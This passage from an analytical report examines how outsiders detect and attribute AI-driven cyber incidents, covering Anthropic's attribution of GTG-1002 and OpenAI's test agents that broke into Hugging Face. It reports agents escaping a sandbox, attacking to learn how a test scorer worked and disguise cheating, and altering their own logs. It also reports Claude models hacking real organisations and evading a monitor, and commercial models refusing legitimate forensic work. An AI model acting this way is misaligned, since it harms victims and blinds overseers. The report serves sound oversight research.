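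Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of the criticism in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This may have protected many potential victims, but it did not let independent analysts test the report. Anthropic therefore had indicators and chose not to publish them. Firms often withhold indicators to avoid alerting hackers, but that reason is weaker here because these hackers had already lost their accounts.

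Klein also qualified the claim about autonomy, saying that people had built the software that directed Claude and that building it was the hardest part of the operation. The 80–90% figure seems to leave out this work.

Klein said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets suited the Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and did nothing on one Chinese holiday. He said he had further evidence that he could not disclose. In December another Anthropic manager, Logan Graham, gave Congress similar evidence, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He added that the hackers took lunch breaks, and cited unspecified technical evidence from the network the group had used to hide its location.

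Working hours are weak evidence here too. The holiday might have narrowed the list of suspects, but neither Klein nor Graham said which one it was. An overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot judge it without the addresses.

Some critics found China an odd suspect. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own tool than to use an American model whose maker might be watching. She wondered whether the hackers wanted to be noticed. Graham's simpler explanation was that the American models were better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives him some support. It accuses seven Chinese AI labs of covertly using Claude to train their own models, in one case through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If Chinese AI companies went to such lengths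 to use Claude, Chinese hackers might also want it, though this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

Other critics suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack. Anthropic did have an interest in the story. It sells AI, and its report ended by recommending AI for cyber defence. Graham also used the case to argue against letting China buy advanced chips. But Meta had an interest too, because it released open models. The case also embarrassed Anthropic when a congressman asked Graham why the company had taken about two weeks to notice that spies were using its product.

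### Whether AI agents could do it

Some readers also doubted that an AI agent could do this kind of work. Murray thought the hackers would have needed Claude Code to perform more reliably than it usually did. But there was already some evidence that an agent could do it. Researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack earlier in 2025, and Graham testified that models had begun to beat people in some hacking competitions.

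Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals, activists and spies using AI agents in cyberattacks, some with systems built on freely available software. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Outside firms have seen such attacks too. Microsoft's *Threat intelligence* page lists a report on "agentic-driven" attacks in which intruders explored cloud systems and deleted resources. AI agents also broke into the AI company Hugging Face without any human attacker.

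This makes Anthropic's account of September 2025 more plausible, but it does not confirm the details. Models improved a great deal in the following year, so what agents could do in 2026 does not show how much Claude did in this campaign. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, asked which tasks AI really accelerated, how often people had to step in and where the model failed, and those questions remain open.

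### Compared with Mandiant's report

Anthropic accused a state, as Mandiant had in 2013, but it gave outsiders much less to work with.

| | Mandiant on APT1 | Anthropic on GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company saw | Victims' networks over seven years, and logins to hijacked servers | The group's use of Claude |
| Indicators published | Over 3,000 | None |
| Case for naming China | Argued at length from logins, online accounts and public documents | Missing from the report; a partial list followed in an interview and in Congress |
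| Later support | An American indictment of five officers, never tried | Officials repeated the claim |

Anthropic probably understood the hackers' aims better than Mandiant did, because it could read their instructions. It also made a more modest accusation, naming a country but no organisation. But Mandiant had published evidence and reasoning that its critics could dispute, while Anthropic's critics could only say that something was missing.

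According to The Stack, Volexity concluded with high confidence a month before Anthropic's report that a group probably linked to China was using language models. Volexity had to infer this from the outside, based on the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and its "nonsensical decisions". Unlike Anthropic, it published indicators that others could use to look for the group.

No government appears to have published its own evidence about GTG-1002. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) treated the campaign as Chinese but cited Anthropic's report. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that China had attacked American organisations, although Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques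 used by defenders, follows Anthropic's description closely but calls the group only a "likely China nexus" actor. In September 2026, Anthropic referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than its earlier "high confidence". This may be loose wording, but the company did not explain the change.

### More evidence in 2026

The September 2026 report answers some of the criticism. It covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and it includes indicators of compromise for several cases. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) contrasted it on this point with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

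Anthropic's best-supported case concerns a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, which Western governments blame for the SolarWinds campaign. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine or military drones. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers.

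Other firms had already reported on the hotel attacks. ReliaQuest, a security firm, described some of the activity on 23 July. On 31 July, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had been watching the campaign since early May. Its evidence came from observing the attacks, while Anthropic's came from its own logs. This is a much better check than GTG-1002 received, but an imperfect one, because Anthropic published six weeks after Microsoft and cited its report.

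The malware names don't help to match the two accounts. The entry for Storm-2945 in Malpedia, a German malware catalogue, mentions CornFlake and ChocoShell, while Anthropic lists PowerChrome, WUEngine and several others. An outsider would have to compare the files to see whether any are the same. The entry, which cites Microsoft, also describes the group's phishing as "AI-augmented", so Microsoft seems to have recognised the use of AI without access to Claude's logs.

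Published hashes may be less useful against such a group. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A hash of the old version would still let other analysts check Anthropic's work, but it would not match the new version.

Logs can also reveal a lot about individuals. Anthropic described a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic did not explain how it knew this, but anyone who uses the same assistant for hacking and job applications leaves a record of both. Anthropic called the operation espionage without naming a sponsor. That caution seems right, because the group scanned foreign governments but concentrated its hands-on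 attacks on victims in China.

OpenAI has found evidence of who employs some of its users. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts that used ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid discovery. Security firms rarely find anything so close to an internal record of an operation. Still, employees exaggerate in status reports, and readers see only the parts OpenAI chooses to quote. Influence operations are easier to check in one respect, because their products end up in public. For example, the June report reproduces an altered picture of a data centre that one account posted on X.

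Google, unusually, both makes the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, so it can look for the same hackers in Gemini's logs and on victims' machines. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company's analysts had found malware that, while running, uses an AI model to write or disguise code. He described the malware only in general terms.

Martin noted that Anthropic's September report gave no overall figures for misuse. A separate Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Like the counts of security firms' reports, the study covers only what the company noticed.

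### What the logs leave out

An account in the logs may not belong to the person using it. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely with stolen access keys, so the requests seemed to come from Anthropic's legitimate customers. Anthropic also reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One of these customers was working with data from a Russian defence agency and presumably did not know that an American company was receiving it.

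Operators also use several services in one operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, so each developer's logs would have contained only part of the work. Anthropic says it cannot see an influence operation once the material leaves Claude. It learned of one Russian operation, run through a radio station in the Central African Republic, from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The project also confirmed the identities of the people involved.

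AI has also made an operation's sophistication weaker evidence of state involvement. Analysts of Stuxnet took the worm's cost and the skill it required as signs that a state had built it. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because one person with AI agents can now do what used to take a team. By that reasoning, its 2025 description of GTG-1002 as "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated" does little to support the claim that a state was responsible.

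AI developers don't have to publish reports of state misuse. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies would stop publishing them if nobody rewarded or required disclosure, since the press tends to blame the developer whose model the hackers used. Developers also have no logs to report from when hackers download an open model and run it on their own computers. In those cases, the victims' records may be the only evidence that AI was involved.

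## Detection of an AI incident by an outside company: Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, publicly reported that it had found an AI agent breaking into its systems. This report from a victim was the first public evidence of the incident, and OpenAI, which developed the agent, did not yet know that its own models were responsible. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic had learned of the operation from its own logs, and the public had to rely on the company's account for most of the details.

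### Two investigations of one intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion by linking several alerts. The company locked the intruder out on Monday 13 July. This was two days after detection, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The weekend may have slowed the response, since Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on "any day of the week".

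Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which blamed an autonomous AI agent system and said the model behind it was unknown. The company had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. A few days later, Axios still could not name a culprit in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

OpenAI described its side in a technical report on 26 August. The two investigations ran separately for most of a week:

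| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Finds the intruder and locks it out | Does not notice the break-in |
| 16 | Announces that an AI agent was responsible | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a Hugging Face customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | Recognises credentials that OpenAI has found | Links the intrusion to its own tests and tells Hugging Face |
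| 21 | | Names its models publicly |

The models had left an isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. While following up on the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the models had stored in someone else's online account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. It had also found the same online account and the name of an OpenAI server.

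These shared indicators connected the two cases within a day. SolarWinds customers had reported similar evidence to the company in 2020, but nobody made the connection for months.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true only in a narrow sense because, according to the August report, the alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own network that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have worked out the rest from the credentials alone, but Hugging Face's records made the match much faster and more certain.

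OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to the same type of test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they investigated a server failure and found that agents had taken control of the server. They fixed several weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

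The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline run from the weekend of the attack to OpenAI's confirmation. For most of that time, OpenAI did not know the answer, so it was not withholding it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats this ignorance as one of the main findings, and it is arguably more worrying than a slow announcement.

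### What the victim's records showed

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between the early morning of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of roughly 160 an hour.

Many of these records came from a computer that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open to the internet. The intruder had worked through that computer, and while stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's logs from it and matched them with its own. Mandiant had learned about APT1's operators in much the same way, by watching the hijacked servers they worked from. Without the recovered logs, Hugging Face would have seen what happened on its own systems but much less of what the agent had tried elsewhere.

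The pace showed automation but, as with GTG-1002, not necessarily AI. Other evidence pointed to an AI agent. The commands came from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, and the software directing them seemed to be built on a harness for security research. A harness is a program that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results to the model. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that Hugging Face noted how quickly such an agent can replace a failed approach. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face did not explain how it had ruled out a person with good scripts, but OpenAI later confirmed that an AI agent was responsible.

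None of this evidence identified the model's developer. A command looks the same whichever model wrote it, and many people can use the same harness. The agent connected through a third party's computer and used credentials belonging to ordinary Hugging Face users. Hugging Face thought the model was either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely available one without restrictions. Both guesses assumed that an attacker had deliberately targeted Hugging Face. The models were in fact an internal OpenAI prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

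The name of OpenAI's server was a better clue, but the intruder could have hijacked that server too. The name became strong evidence only when OpenAI could say what had been running on it.

Hugging Face also inferred a motive, but it was only partly right. The only customer content the agent had opened was five datasets that seemed to concern ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was using, and a related test. Hugging Face concluded that the agent wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI had written much the same on 21 July. Outside investigators later read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that the agents could already generate the answers. The agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Hugging Face could hardly have guessed this from a list of stolen files, and OpenAI was not even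 using the kind of scorer the agents expected.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face needed AI to read thousands of events quickly, and it first tried commercial models over the internet. These refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but Forlini later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

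Hugging Face instead downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The company says it finished in hours work that would usually have taken days, and that the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. It advised other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

That advice makes sense for a company with powerful computers and staff who know how to use them. A hospital or a ship-broker would more likely depend on a security firm, which could face the same refusals unless AI developers gave it special access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack.

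### The terms of the outside assessment

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. METR tests what AI models can do, and Redwood works on keeping such models under control. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model.

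OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they mostly studied the last week of it. They could examine the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation, but could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. They also could not examine incidents during training in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work. The investigators could state whether it had removed something important, and they reported no important removals beyond those marked in the text. One marked removal concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

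Within these limits they saw a great deal, including about 1,300 transcripts that contained the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack, whereas Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular. Most of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some outside process had shut them down. Hugging Face ended the intrusion, but much of the activity had already subsided.

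The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and checked whether the agents that sent them appeared in the set. From this they estimated that agents in the set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check, although OpenAI also supplied the messages.

Two problems are harder to fix. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. They also couldn't read all the text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues admit they could not rule out deliberate deception.

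The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in more than 7% of them, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they suggest that a developer's logs need protection from the AI as well as from people. Hugging Face's records are a useful check because some came from machines OpenAI did not control. But the two companies' accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

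The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The agreement with OpenAI fell well short of that because it did not cover the company's own decisions.

### Incidents that nobody outside recognised

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving only six runs in total, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The tests should have had no internet connection, but somebody had set them up wrongly.

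Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. The earliest incidents dated from April.

One of the three did set off an outside alarm. Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The defences treated it as ordinary malware from an unknown account, and the removal did not reveal that an AI developer had lost control of a test.

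In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first review had overlooked. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had not noticed for about seven months despite having a full record of it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found nothing else as serious.

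Anthropic changed its interpretation too. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions reckless, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. It also found that one of its new types of monitoring would have missed the PyPI incident, because Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but its first explanation was more comfortable for the company, and no outsider had the transcripts needed to challenge it.

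METR has better terms for this second investigation than it had at OpenAI. It has at least eight weeks, it can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

A smaller case shows that an outsider may see too little to recognize an AI incident. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, which was the right decision and protected the murder inquiry. But police websites presumably receive plenty of nonsense from people, and an officer would have had no reason to connect this message to an AI company. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

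People outside the AI developers did better in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, which the programmer refused. The institute discovered the incident separately, when its general network monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said these incidents had different causes, but in each case nobody had been monitoring the tests properly.

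Hugging Face was an unusual victim because, like FireEye in 2020, it found the intruder in its own network and had the skills to investigate. The intrusion also involved hundreds of agents over several days, which made it easier to notice than one false tip or an hour-long upload.

### A false alarm

Outsiders can also report an AI incident when none has happened. In August 2025 ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, in samples on the file-checking website VirusTotal. The program used an open-weight model to write its attack scripts as it ran.

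Researchers at New York University soon recognised the program as the prototype from their study of automated ransomware. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. ESET had said that it looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, so its technical reading was largely correct. But many readers took the announcement to mean that criminals had started using such a tool.

ESET had the program but no victim's records to compare with it, while Hugging Face had a victim's records but not the model. In both cases, the people who had built the program or model came forward within days and supplied the missing information, which a criminal gang would not have done.

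### Whether the cybersecurity model carries over

Private firms have been able to expose state hackers because several conditions usually hold. For AI incidents, they hold only in some cases.

| Condition | State cyber operation | Hugging Face, 2026 | Incident inside a laboratory or state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims hold records | Usually | Yes | Only the developer or agency has them |
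| Others can check indicators | Often, if a firm publishes them | Yes; a match identified the developer | No |
| Customers pay for detection | Yes | Partly | No, except the developer or agency itself |
| Rivals can observe | Yes, in several countries | A few companies saw fragments | Hardly ever |
| Somebody can confirm | Sometimes prosecutors or leaks; rarely the accused state | Yes, the developer | Only if the developer or state agrees, or somebody leaks |

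An AI agent that attacks another company leaves much the same traces as a human hacker, so the first condition applies well here too. The victim must keep good records, though, and may also need luck. Hugging Face could reconstruct so much because the agent had left logs on a computer that the company managed to reach in time.

Shared indicators were useful to Hugging Face and OpenAI, but they may be less useful to other companies. When Mandiant published APT1's domains, other companies could use them to search for a group that was still active. OpenAI has shut down the internal prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol is still in use, but another agent running on any model would probably use different accounts and addresses. Information about the agent's methods may stay useful for longer. The security company Elastic used Hugging Face's published timeline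 to work out which of the agent's steps defenders could detect. Defenders can use rules that detect such steps without knowing whether the next intruder is a person or a machine.

Security firms have a commercial reason to watch for AI agents that attack their customers, but little commercial reason to find out why an agent behaved as it did. Once a product has blocked the intrusion, a customer may not care whether the intruder was a criminal's tool or an escaped test. Firms can also end up working for the company whose models carried out the attack. In this case, OpenAI's lawyers hired CrowdStrike, one of the firms best known for exposing state hackers, to help with the investigation. CrowdStrike's findings may still be accurate, but OpenAI decides which of them to publish.

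Fewer rival companies can examine the evidence of an AI incident than of a conventional cyberattack. Several antivirus companies had copies of Stuxnet, but only OpenAI had its agents' transcripts. Anthropic could search its own records after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta also disclosed an incident, but none of the three could check another's records. Modal and a few other outside services each saw part of what happened. If OpenAI had kept quiet, they might eventually have worked out the rest, but they might also have blamed somebody else. Bruce Schneier thought the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. Hugging Face used a Chinese model in its investigation.

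OpenAI confirmed its responsibility within about a day of making the link, which no government has done for any operation described here. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI deserves some credit for the admission, but denial would have been risky because Hugging Face already had the matching credentials and the name of the server, and law enforcement knew about the case.

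Outside detection mostly fails if an incident stays inside the laboratory's own systems. In May, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages on an internal server, and on 19 July agents gained administrator control of part of its research systems. The public knows about both events because OpenAI described them. No outside company had telemetry from those machines, no customer complained, and the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded both events. If OpenAI had never noticed the activity, or had decided not to mention it, nobody outside the company could have corrected the record, although an employee might have spoken out.

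A secret state programme would be harder still to observe. A government can punish staff who talk and refuse entry to outside investigators. Foreign spies might learn of an accident, but they would often keep quiet to protect their source. Stuxnet became public because it spread to computers its makers did not control, and officials later talked to journalists. An accident in a military AI project could become public in the same ways, but only after it had spread or someone had broken secrecy rules.

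### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

One proposed remedy is to make companies report their own incidents. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. SAFE would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them.

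According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited somebody else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would also have to report some near misses. Members would keep the prompts, the agent's actions and the credentials it used. A mistaken belief that the target was simulated would not excuse them from reporting, so Anthropic's first explanation in July would not have exempted it.

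The draft sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a first, confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on what has been fixed | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

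The companies in the July cases already disclosed incidents about this quickly, counting from when they recognised an incident. Hugging Face went public three days after it shut out the intruder, and OpenAI one day after it made the link. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and published them the following Thursday, four business days later. The long delays came before anyone had recognised what was happening, so a reporting deadline would not have helped Anthropic find its January incident any sooner.

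SAFE could have helped more in May. By then OpenAI's agents were using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, and one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. A report then could have warned Hugging Face about six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI would have had to be a SAFE member, connect the two observations, and realise that they mattered, and its leaders missed the significance of similar activity in July.

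Cybersecurity Dive points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance. The exchange would therefore start without the two companies whose incidents prompted it and could not compel them to take part.

The draft also lacks a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose damaging facts about themselves. SAFE's supporters compare it to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. After SolarWinds, Kevin Mandia also used aviation as a model when he proposed a channel for sharing evidence of cyberattacks. But an AI company can't be sure, as pilots can, that it won't be punished for what it reports. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law, and a detailed report to SAFE might help them do so. Government agencies could also join as observers, which may worry a company's lawyers even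 if those agencies have no control. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little resistance to the proposal, but members' support won't really be tested until one of them has something embarrassing to report.

Another Nvidia executive compared the harness, which records everything an agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is helpful as long as the agent can't alter the recording, but some agents at OpenAI had learned to alter theirs on a small scale. SAFE would need its members to store their records where the agents could not reach them.

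When the draft appeared, SAFE had no launch date and no way to accept reports. The draft was a request for comments, and anyone could suggest changes.

The plan also does little for outsiders who come across something odd. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often do not know where to report a flaw in an AI system, and that a report to one developer does not reach the others. The initiative has built a reporting channel. A channel like this could help software library maintainers or police who suspect an AI agent, but the Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect one.
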